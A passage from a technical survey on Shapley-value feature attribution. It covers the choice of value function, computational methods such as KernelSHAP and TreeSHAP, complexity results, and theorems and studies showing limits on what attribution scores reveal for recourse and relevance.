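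Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive feature and C is a perfectly correlated one that isn't, two fairness audits of the same model can give different results depending on whether they include C. Interventional draws avoid this problem when the model doesn't use C, because C then scores zero and the other scores stay the same.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional draws are correct in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number that goes into the model. A person's height and weight are related, but a programmer can change the height in the input and leave the weight unchanged. Setting some inputs therefore has no effect on the others, which should keep their usual distribution. On this view, KernelSHAP already estimates the right quantity, and attempts to bring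 it closer to Lundberg and Lee's definition are a mistake.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, had made such an attempt. They accepted the conditional definition and warned that KernelSHAP "may give very wrong explanations" when features are correlated, even for a linear model. Both teams ran simulations, but these cannot settle which definition is better, because each team measured errors against its own definition of the correct answer. Aas and colleagues treated the conditional Shapley values as the true ones. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average, which equals the interventional score.

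Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know how the bank's model works, so the explanation should be "true to the model". A biologist looking for genes that influence a disease is more interested in the relationships in the data, which many models might capture equally well, so the explanation should be "true to the data".

They tested both cases. For loans, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They then set each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with interventional scores than with conditional ones. This is expected for a linear model, because changing a feature that the model ignores cannot change the prediction. The experiment also isn't a realistic test of advice to applicants,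 who cannot change their age to the average.

For biology, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did. But the interventional scores improved to about the same level when the team replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. So even for someone who wants to learn about the data, changing the model may be more practical than changing the value function.

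Researchers still disagree about which version to use by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, use interventional draws by default, and calls the choice "not a settled matter". *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) offers a decomposition that unifies the two instead of choosing one.

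### Estimating which values fit

Conditional draws require the distribution of the missing features given each possible set of known ones, and d features have 2ᵈ such sets. The obvious way to estimate these distributions is to use the training rows that match the input on the known features, but continuous measurements rarely match exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input that shares no feature value with any other row. Once one feature is known, the only matching row is the input itself, so the first feature in any order gets all the credit. Each feature comes first equally often, so all features receive the same score, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data produced this result. Counting close values as matches helped, but the scores then varied with the definition of "close".

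Aas and colleagues instead estimated the distribution, for example by assuming that the features are multivariate normal, or by giving more weight to training rows that resemble the input. In 2020, Frye and colleagues proposed two methods for larger datasets. One trains a generative model to fill in the missing features, and the other trains a model to predict v(S) directly, which is more stable but less flexible. More recent work uses tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance to make predictions on new tables. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the need for this extra modelling as a disadvantage of the conditional approach. If the extra model is wrong, the explanation can be wrong even if the original model works perfectly.

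The original TreeSHAP avoided the need for a second model by using the proportion of training examples that reach each leaf of a tree. Frye and colleagues checked whether this gives conditional scores. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD, based on their use of ten other drugs. TreeSHAP's scores resembled the interventional scores more than the conditional ones.

They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of drugs and computed Shapley values from the accuracy of these forests. The results agreed with the conditional scores of the original forest. This supports calling conditional scores true to the data, since they matched a direct measure of how much each feature helps predict the answer.

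### Adding causal knowledge

Correlations alone do not show which feature influences which. Frye, Rowat and Feige designed asymmetric Shapley values to include this causal information. The method uses conditional draws but gives up the symmetry axiom, averaging only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. A cause then receives credit for everything it reveals about its effects, which receive credit only for what they add.

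In an experiment on census data, a network was trained to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. The asymmetric Shapley values were calculated with age, sex, native country and race placed before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) recommends asymmetric values for measuring the importance of genes.

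Kumar and colleagues write that with this method, a duplicate column would no longer affect the other scores. That is true only if the copy always comes last. Suppose B causes C in the earlier example. Three orders put B before C, and averaging them equally gives 3.33 to A, 6.67 to B and zero to C. When C always comes last, A and B keep their original scores of 3 and 7.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep symmetry and change the value function instead:

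v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The notation do(X_S = x_S) means setting the features in S to the values x_S, rather than observing that they have those values. Janzing and colleagues apply it to a model's inputs, where one number can be changed without changing the others, while Heskes and colleagues apply it to features in the world, where changing one can change others.

One of their examples is a model that predicts bike rentals. The season influences the temperature, but the model uses only the temperature. They compare two days at 13°C, one in autumn and one in winter. To add some numbers, suppose that each degree means 100 more rentals, and that the average temperature is 12°C over the year, 14°C in autumn and 4°C in winter. On both days the model predicts 100 rentals more than average.

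| Method | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature | Winter: season | Winter: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| Causal | +100 | 0 | −400 | +500 |
| Asymmetric causal | +200 | −100 | −800 | +900 |

The interventional scores are the same on both days. The causal scores differ because 13°C is cool for autumn but warm for winter. The difference is larger with asymmetric causal scores, which put the season first.

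Conditional and causal draws would give the same scores in this example, but not if the model used the season and ignored the temperature, like the hotel occupancy model that Heskes and colleagues describe. Conditional draws would still credit the temperature because it correlates with the season, while causal draws would give it zero because warming the air would not change the season.

Asymmetric scores can also change when the user adds a causal link that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each feature has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4. If the user adds a causal link of zero strength from x₁ to x₂, the asymmetric scores become 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂.

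All these methods need information that the data may not contain. Users of the software package *shapr* (2025) must supply at least a partial causal order. For causal Shapley values, they must also state which groups of features are subject to confounding, meaning that a hidden common cause may explain their correlation. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

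### Reporting the choice

The scores depend on the values that replace missing features, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also stresses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore argues that a study that does not specify such choices "has reported an underdetermined quantity". It proposes a checklist of ten items that every study should report, including the baseline or set of reference cases, the value function, the exact output that the scores explain, how the study groups its features, and any known weaknesses of the method in that setting.

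In a worked example, a model estimates default risk from 14 columns of credit data. The report states that TreeSHAP used interventional draws with 1,000 reference cases from the training data. It adds that the scores understate the joint effect of income and debt-to-income ratio because the two have a correlation of 0.71. For tabular data, the survey recommends interventional TreeSHAP by default, along with a discussion of conditional scores if one column is a function of another.

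The checklist is only a proposal, and it leaves the choice of value function to the researcher. But stating that choice prevents a common misreading, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether a high score for income means that the model uses income or only that income correlates with something the model uses.

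## The cost of computing Shapley values

A feature's Shapley value depends on the model's output for every possible set of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of sets. Software can therefore compute exact Shapley values only for small inputs or for models with a structure that simplifies the calculation, and it estimates them in all other cases.

### Why the exact formula is expensive

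Each of the d features can be present or absent, so there are 2ᵈ possible sets. Every set's value, v(S), has a non-zero weight in every feature's score, so if nothing is known about the model, skipping even one set leaves the scores undetermined.

| Features | Sets | Time at one millisecond per set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10²⁹⁰ years |

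These times assume one model call per set. If v(S) is an average over 100 background rows, 30 features take more than three years.

The model's output for most individual sets of features has little effect on a Shapley value. With 30 features, the output for any one set of 15 has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A random sample of sets can therefore give a good estimate.

### Sampling orders

The simplest estimate averages the marginal contributions over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. One order takes d + 1 evaluations of v and gives one marginal contribution per feature. The average has no systematic error, but halving its random error takes four times as many orders.

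In the review "not good", the word "good" contributes −0.3 in one order and +0.4 in the other. Its score is the average, +0.05, but the standard deviation of a single contribution is 0.35. With 100 random orders, the standard error is 0.035, and about 7% of estimates would have the wrong sign. Sampling is unnecessary for two words, but larger inputs have the same problem when a feature's contributions vary widely around a small average.

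### Sampling for KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP estimates all the scores together. It draws sets with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel, evaluates v(S) for each, and fits a linear surrogate that satisfies completeness. *Shapley Values* (2025), a study of paired sampling, points out that if the features do not interact, the fit is exact once the sample contains enough different sets to determine the scores. Otherwise the scores depend on which sets KernelSHAP draws. Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used 3 of 100. It reached a similar accuracy to sampling feature orders with fewer model calls.

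The original KernelSHAP didn't estimate its own error or show users how many samples to take. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran it 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset. Nearly all the error came from variation between runs rather than systematic bias, and the variance was inversely proportional to the number of samples. They used this pattern to add confidence intervals and a rule that stops sampling once the largest standard deviation is, for example, below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

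Covert and Lee also proposed paired sampling, in which the software evaluates the complement of every set it draws. The original KernelSHAP needed between 2.5 and 13.7 times as many samples as the paired version to reach the same error on four datasets, and about 9 times as many on average.

Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, use a fact that helps to explain why pairing works. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which stays the same when a set is swapped for its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values, and a pair of evaluations is enough to calculate it:

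v_odd(S) = (v(S) − v(complement of S)) / 2

For the review, the odd part is 0.2 for the blank text, −0.25 for "not", 0.25 for "good" and −0.2 for the full text. "Good" now adds 0.05 whether it comes before or after "not", so the noise has disappeared. Larger inputs still need many pairs, but none of the remaining error comes from the even part.

The number of samples needed grows far more slowly than the number of sets. According to *Adalina* (2026), if the outputs stay within a fixed range, an unbiased version of KernelSHAP needs at most on the order of d log d / ε² evaluations for d features to keep the total error below ε with high probability. Going from 30 features to 1,000 raises this bound by a factor of about 70, while the number of sets grows by a factor of 2⁹⁷⁰.

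### TreeSHAP on a small tree

Some models have a structure that makes sampling unnecessary. Linear models have a simple formula for the scores, and for a function that outputs the largest of its M inputs, Lundberg and Lee found an algorithm whose running time grows with M². For decision trees, the most important case, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes the scores directly from the tree.

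One of their examples is a tree that predicts disease risk. It checks for a cough and then for a fever, and a quarter of the training cases end up in each leaf.

| Leaf | Output |
|---|---|
| No cough, no fever | 0 |
| No cough, fever | 0 |
| Cough, no fever | 10 |
| Cough and fever | 90 |

For a patient with both symptoms, the output is 90, and the average output is 25. To calculate v(S), the algorithm follows the patient's branch wherever the tree checks a feature in S. Where the tree checks a feature not in S, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training cases. This gives v(∅) = 25, v(cough) = 50, v(fever) = 45 and v(both) = 90. The cough adds 25 if it comes first and 45 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 35. The fever adds 20 or 40, so its score is 30.

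Repeating this for every set would take exponential time. TreeSHAP obtains the same scores by going through the leaves instead. For each feature on the path to a leaf, it stores two numbers. The first, o, is 1 if the patient's value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away. The second, z, is the share of training cases that take the branch towards the leaf. When a path has two features, i and j, the leaf adds the following amount to the score of i:

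leaf output × (oᵢ − zᵢ) × (oⱼ + zⱼ) / 2

The last factor averages over the two possibilities for j, present and missing. In this tree every z is 0.5.

| Leaf | Added to cough | Added to fever |
|---|---|---|
| Cough and fever | 90 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 33.75 | 90 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 33.75 |
| Cough, no fever | 10 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.25 | 10 × (−0.5) × 0.75 = −3.75 |
| The two leaves without a cough | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 35 | 30 |

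On a longer path, the other features can be present or missing in many combinations. The Shapley weights depend only on how many features are present, so TreeSHAP keeps one running total for each number of features instead of listing every combination. It updates these totals at every split. At the leaf, it takes each feature out of the totals in turn to find that feature's score. If the tree splits on the same feature twice, TreeSHAP replaces the first entry with a combined one.

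For T trees with at most L leaves and a maximum depth of D, TreeSHAP runs in O(TLD²) time, compared with O(TL2ᴹ) for the direct calculation with M features. For a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, it explained a prediction in 0.08 seconds.

An older shortcut, which Ando Saabas proposed in 2014, follows only the patient's own path and credits the feature at each split with the resulting change in the average output. In this tree the cough gets 50 − 25 = 25 and the fever gets 90 − 50 = 40, although the cough matters more. In a second tree, which checks for fever first and outputs 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, Saabas's method gives the cough 40, a higher score than in the first tree, even though the second tree depends on the cough less. TreeSHAP gives the cough 35 in the first tree and 30 in the second.

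### Speed and the popularity of SHAP

When a method relies on sampling, its running time depends heavily on how long each model call takes. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took under three seconds for a 1,000-tree forest and about ten minutes for an Inception image. With 5,000 altered copies, each call to the forest took at most 0.6 milliseconds. If they used as many for the image, each call took about 0.12 seconds. TreeSHAP avoids these repeated calls, but it works only for trees, so it would not have helped with Inception.

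In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues described tree ensembles as the most popular non-linear models, and found them more accurate than neural networks on three medical datasets. One dataset covered 10,745 visits by patients with chronic kidney disease. Computing scores for it by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time, and computing scores for pairs of features would have taken more than three years. With TreeSHAP, analysts could explain every case in a dataset and plot the results together. One such plot, for a model of mortality, showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

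TreeSHAP also became part of XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used packages for training tree ensembles. Users of tabular data could therefore get repeatable scores without choosing a kernel width or a number of samples, which largely explains why SHAP became the standard method for such data. The journal version of the TreeSHAP paper, *From local explanations to global understanding with explainable AI for trees*, has more than 7,000 citations in Scopus.

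### Which models allow exact scores

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Many counting problems seem to have no such algorithm. One example is counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which belongs to a class of problems called #P (pronounced "sharp P"). A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in #P. Most computer scientists believe no #P-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

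In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) studied exact SHAP scores with Lundberg and Lee's conditional value function. They proved that when the features are independent, computing the scores is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. By completeness, subtracting all the scores from the prediction gives the average. They also showed how to recover the scores from the model's averages under several altered sets of feature probabilities.

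| Distribution of the data | Model | Exact SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | Linear regression, decision trees, random forests and other sums of trees | Polynomial time |
| Independent features | Logistic regression, neural networks with sigmoid activations, naive Bayes classifiers | #P-hard |
| Naive Bayes (features independent once the value of one of them is known) | Even a model that outputs a single feature | NP-hard |
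| The rows of a dataset, each equally likely | Even a model that outputs a single feature | #P-hard |

NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

Logistic regression is a surprising entry because it is one of the simplest models in use. The proof uses it to count the ways to split a set of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For example, a logistic regression with three binary features can represent selections from the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which total 6. With very large weights, it can output almost 1 if the selected numbers sum to more than 3 and almost 0 otherwise. Three of the eight possible selections exceed 3, so the average output is about 3/8. Each of those three has a complement that sums to less than 3, which accounts for six of the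 eight. The other two, {3} and {1, 2}, must sum to exactly 3, so they form an equal split. A fast way to compute the average would therefore also give a fast way to count equal splits.

The result applies to the predicted probability. Logistic regression first computes the log-odds as a linear function of the features, then converts them into the probability. Scores for the log-odds are easy to compute, so a user can often avoid the problem by explaining the log-odds instead, but the scores then add up on a less familiar scale.

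Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, examined classifiers that output 0 or 1, again with independent features. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm for classifiers written as decomposable and deterministic logical circuits. Decomposable means that the inputs to an "and" gate never share a feature, and deterministic means that no two inputs to an "or" gate are ever true at once. Binary decision trees qualify because each case follows only one path. If either property is missing, the problem becomes #P-hard.

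These theorems concern exact scores in the worst case, and good estimates may still be easy to compute. Arenas and colleagues also proved a limit on estimates for rules in disjunctive normal form, such as "approve if income is high and debt is low, or if the applicant owns a home and has a job". Under widely believed assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee scores within any chosen percentage of the true values for such rules. Even deciding which of two features has the lower score is intractable in general.

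The guarantees for sampling are consistent with this because they limit the absolute error. If the true score is 0.000001, an estimate of 0.001 is close in absolute terms but a thousand times too large. Sampling can therefore find the features with large scores but fail to rank those whose scores are nearly equal.

### Learned explainers and newer estimators

An amortized explainer does most of its computation in advance. FastSHAP, which *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* describes as a distillation-based proxy, trains a second neural network to predict the scores. During training, it samples inputs and feature sets S and adjusts the network until the baseline output plus the scores of the features in S comes close to v(S). The trained network can then explain a new prediction in a single pass. This suits services that explain many predictions of the same model, but the training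 also takes computation, and the network may be inaccurate on inputs unlike those it trained on.

Other recent methods are designed to get more information from each model call. Leverage SHAP (2025) changes the sampling probabilities. With ten features, KernelSHAP draws a single-feature set about 20% of the time and a five-feature set 7% of the time. Leverage SHAP draws every size equally often, about 11% each, and corrects for this in the regression. *PolySHAP* (2026) reports that the change in sampling improves the estimates, although the bound in *Adalina* has the same order for both ways of sampling.

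*PolySHAP* also adds interactions to the surrogate. For "not good", a surrogate with one extra term for the pair fits all four outputs exactly, and the Shapley values follow from its coefficients. With 30 features, however, there are 435 pairs, and the number of samples needed for the guarantee grows slightly faster than the number of terms. (SPEX and ProxySPEX, designed for language models, reduce this burden by assuming that only a few interactions matter.)

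*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits a linear model or a tree ensemble to the sampled values of v and computes that model's Shapley values. It then corrects these Shapley values using the sampled differences between v and the fitted model. The correction adds less noise when the fit is better. Across eight datasets, the mean error of the linear version ranged from about 0.00000002 to 0.0022, so a sample size that works well for one model may be far too small for another.

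ShaplEIG, from 2026, chooses the sets one at a time. It uses a statistical model of v to pick the set whose evaluation should most reduce the uncertainty about the scores. This requires fewer model calls, but the calculations between calls can take hours or days. ShapleyOG models only the odd part of v and updates its settings less often, which makes these calculations up to 1,634 times faster with similar accuracy. In tests by Rundel and colleagues, ShapleyOG had a lower average error than the best non-adaptive methods in the same total time when a model call took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand calls were enough. At that speed, 3,000 calls take five minutes. For faster models, simpler sampling may still be better.

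### What a precise score still depends on

Exact scores take little computation for linear models and for trees when the missing values come from interventional draws. For most neural networks with more than a few dozen features, the scores are estimates, and users need to know how much they vary between runs. Even an exact score can be the wrong measure for a given purpose.

Van den Broeck and colleagues illustrate this with the original TreeSHAP, whose designers meant it to compute conditional scores. A dataset has two binary features. The rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur twice, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) once. The tree checks x₁ first. Suppose it outputs 90 for (0, 0) and 0 for (1, 0), and only x₂ = 0 is known. Two of the three rows with x₂ = 0 also have x₁ = 0, so the conditional average is 60. TreeSHAP gives 45 because it uses the share of all rows with x₁ = 0, which is half, instead of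 the share among rows with x₂ = 0.

In this example, 45 is the correct interventional score but not the correct conditional score. The hardness theorem for datasets implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can correct TreeSHAP's conditional scores in general unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. Similarly, the confidence intervals for KernelSHAP measure how much the score would vary with another sample of sets, but not how much it would change with another value function.

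## What the scores provably cannot tell

A Shapley value can be exact, with a baseline that everyone accepts, and still mislead its reader. People often use a score to find out what would happen if the feature changed. A rejected applicant may ask whether a higher income would get the loan approved, and a radiologist may ask whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark on the X-ray. Researchers have proved that for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than guessing.

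### The wrong sign with one feature

When a model has only one feature, every method that satisfies completeness must give that feature the same score, f(x) minus the average output over the baseline inputs.

The model f(x) = 0.8x² − x outputs −0.2 at x = 1. At two equally likely baseline inputs, √0.75 and −√0.75 (about ±0.87), it outputs about −0.27 and 1.47, which average 0.6. The score is therefore −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. But the slope at x = 1 is +0.6, so a small decrease in x lowers the output, even though the negative score seems to suggest that it would raise it.

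Both numbers are correct. The score is negative because the output at −0.87 is very high, but that output does not affect the slope at x = 1.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied a family of such models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. It proved that for baselines like this one, the score and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of the models. With n = 2 and the two baseline inputs above, the signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

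The same problem occurs with the review "not good". The word "good" has a Shapley value of +0.05, yet deleting it raises the output from 0.1 to 0.4.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP have both properties.

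The theorem treats the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves by at most δ from its current value and the other features stay the same. The user must choose between two candidate answers, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", using only the scores. The user may follow any rule for choosing, including a random one.

Two probabilities describe how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability of choosing the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second answer when that one is true. Each is the probability for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

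specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always giving the first answer achieves 1 + 0. Therefore, no way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than a guess that ignores the model.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some values more than δ away. If the baseline is the training data, one example that far away is enough. Second, the possible models include functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and follow straight lines further away. Large enough ReLU networks can represent such functions.

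A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a feature x has the value 0 and a baseline value of 3, and the user asks how the output changes when x moves by at most 1. Model A outputs x up to x = 1, then falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 3. Model B outputs −x up to x = 1, then rises in a straight line to 0 at x = 3. Increasing x slightly from 0 raises A's output and lowers B's, but both models get a score of 0, because the score is the output at x = 0 minus the output at x = 3. If both models instead output −5 at x = 3, both scores would be +5.

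One can adjust the lines to give any two behaviours the same score, or to give very different scores to two models that are identical near the input. Some different models must share a score, since a score is only a summary, but Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such models can differ in exactly the behaviour the user is asking about.

### Consequences for recourse and spurious features

Recourse is the ability to get a better decision by changing one's own features. The simplest recourse question is whether raising a feature increases the output more, on average, than lowering it. For spurious features, the question is whether the output stays the same or changes by at least some amount ε when the feature changes. The theorem applies to both questions, so a positive score doesn't guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the model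 ignores the feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues found the second mistake in a study by Liu and colleagues of which eligibility criteria clinical trials could drop. Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how the treatment affects survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because its proof needs features with more than a few possible values, and a trial can only apply a criterion or drop it. But effects can also cancel for features with only two values, as they nearly do for the word "good".

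Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for small enough changes to a feature, the plain gradient always distinguishes a model that is sensitive to that feature from one that is not. Complete and linear methods can fail even for such small changes, because their scores still depend on the model's outputs at the baseline, which may be far from the input.

### Tests on trained networks

The theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including credit approval and the origin of wines, and on three datasets of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset, chose 20 test cases, and shifted one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range. They used the resulting outputs to determine the correct answers. For recourse, they checked whether the average output was higher after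 an increase than after a decrease. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of features.

They then tried to predict these answers from the scores, using the signed score for recourse and its absolute value for spurious features, with 40 thresholds.

| Method | Tabular data | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and Integrated Gradients | Near chance in almost all tests | Near chance |
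| Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME | Much better than chance in some tests, near chance in others | Near chance |

Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the simpler methods did better on tabular data because the networks had learned fairly simple functions, so the slope at one point was a good guide to how the function behaved nearby. No method was reliable on images. But the tabular results matter more in practice, because the image tests treated each pixel as a feature, and few people need to know how changing a single pixel would affect the output.

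The recourse test also put SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage. In a linear model, a feature with a positive coefficient gets a positive SHAP score for people whose value is above average and a negative score for people whose value is below it, although an increase would help both groups. Someone who knows the average can correct for this, but the test used only the score. This may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse when its baseline was each feature's average than when it was each feature's lowest value, since no one can be below the lowest value. The theorem allows the user to know the input and the baseline, so this objection applies only to the experiment.

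### Which models and uses escape

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their behaviour near one point is the same everywhere else. It still applies to models without interactions, since models A and B have only one feature, and to models with a limit on how steep they can be. The theorem as stated does not cover decision trees, because their outputs change in steps. However, the same construction works with steps instead of sloping lines, so large tree ensembles have the same problem. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but have not proved one.

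The theorem limits what the scores for one input can reveal, but analysts can learn more by explaining a whole dataset and plotting each feature's scores against its values, as they often do. If the model has no interactions, the interventional SHAP scores for a feature trace the exact curve that the model has learned for it, shifted by a constant. Such a plot would distinguish model A from model B. If the model has interactions, points with the same feature value can have different scores, and the plot shows only an average effect. This is a good defence of using SHAP to explore tabular models, but it doesn't help a person who receives a single explanation.

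### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to change the feature and see what the model does. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, one can try n random values within the range of interest and check whether the output changes. If the model ignores the feature, this test never gives a false alarm. If the output does change by at least ε somewhere in the range, the test detects it with a probability of at least

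1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the steepest slope the model can have. Suppose L is 1 and the question is whether a change of up to 0.05 in the feature can move the output by 0.01. Five evaluations then detect the sensitivity with a probability of 92%.

The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels containing a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations give a sensitivity of over 90%. That is more than the 5,000 LIME usually uses, but KernelSHAP can need even more.

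Cheon, Friedler and Ustun developed a similar method for loan decisions in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Many lenders list the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon and colleagues call these "reasons without recourse" when changing the listed features would not help the applicant get the loan.

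One of their examples is a model that approves loans only for people under 60 with savings of at least 60,000. In the data, 40 of 160 people meet both conditions, so the average output is 0.25. For a person over 60 with savings below 60,000, the output is 0, and age and savings each have a Shapley value of −0.125. Half of the difference from the average is attributed to savings, although no amount of saving would get this person a loan.

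The responsiveness score of a feature is the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. Suppose a model rejects a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one. It would also approve them with a guarantor. The score is 2/3 for the number of loans, 1 for the guarantor and 0 for age, which the applicant cannot change. Someone who knows the domain has to specify which changes are possible and what side effects they have. For example, an applicant who waits for a longer account history also gets older.

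Cheon and colleagues also explained a real prediction from a model trained on a public credit dataset. The four features with the highest SHAP scores were all useless to the applicant. Some, such as age, were impossible to change, and others, such as credit utilization, would not have led to approval at any value. Only monthly income and having multiple credit lines could have changed the decision on their own, and neither was among these four.

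Responsiveness scores consider one feature at a time, so if every feature scores zero, the applicant could have no way to get approved or could need to change two features together. The scores also don't measure effort. If the permitted incomes go up to a billion dollars, nearly all of them will be high enough for approval, so income may score close to 1 even if the applicant would have to double their salary.

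Lenders could reply that the law asks for reasons, and that age may have been one. Cheon and colleagues accept that attribution methods can identify genuine reasons for a decision. Adverse action notices are also meant to expose discrimination and errors in an applicant's data, and a feature that nobody can change may matter for both. But an applicant who wants to know what to do next needs a method that tests possible changes.

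### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, criticize Shapley values by comparing them with a strict logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

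*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The model has two features and four possible inputs, all equally likely.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. The expected output is 0.75 if neither feature is known, 1 if only x₁ is known, and 1.25 if only x₂ is known. Adding x₁ raises the expected output by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding x₂ raises the expected output by 0.5 if it comes first and has no effect if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25, and it gets all the credit despite having no influence on this prediction.

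The features are independent here, so interventional and conditional draws give the same scores. Létoffé and colleagues also describe the same problem in a continuous model with a limited slope, so it is not confined to models with a few discrete outputs.

To see how common such cases are, *Explainability is NOT a Game* examines every function that takes four yes-or-no features and gives a yes-or-no answer, apart from the two that always give the same answer. There are 65,534 such functions, each with 16 possible inputs.

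| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature scores higher than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score of all, ignoring signs | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The figures in the middle column are high because one bad case among 16 inputs is enough to count a function. The last column gives a better idea of what a user would encounter. The most serious error is rare, but one prediction in ten has features in the wrong order. These percentages weight every possible function equally, though, and trained models are not a random sample of functions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that functions with these errors exist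 for any number of features above two or three, depending on the problem. Their proof constructs examples and does not show how often a trained model would resemble them.

### Corrected scores

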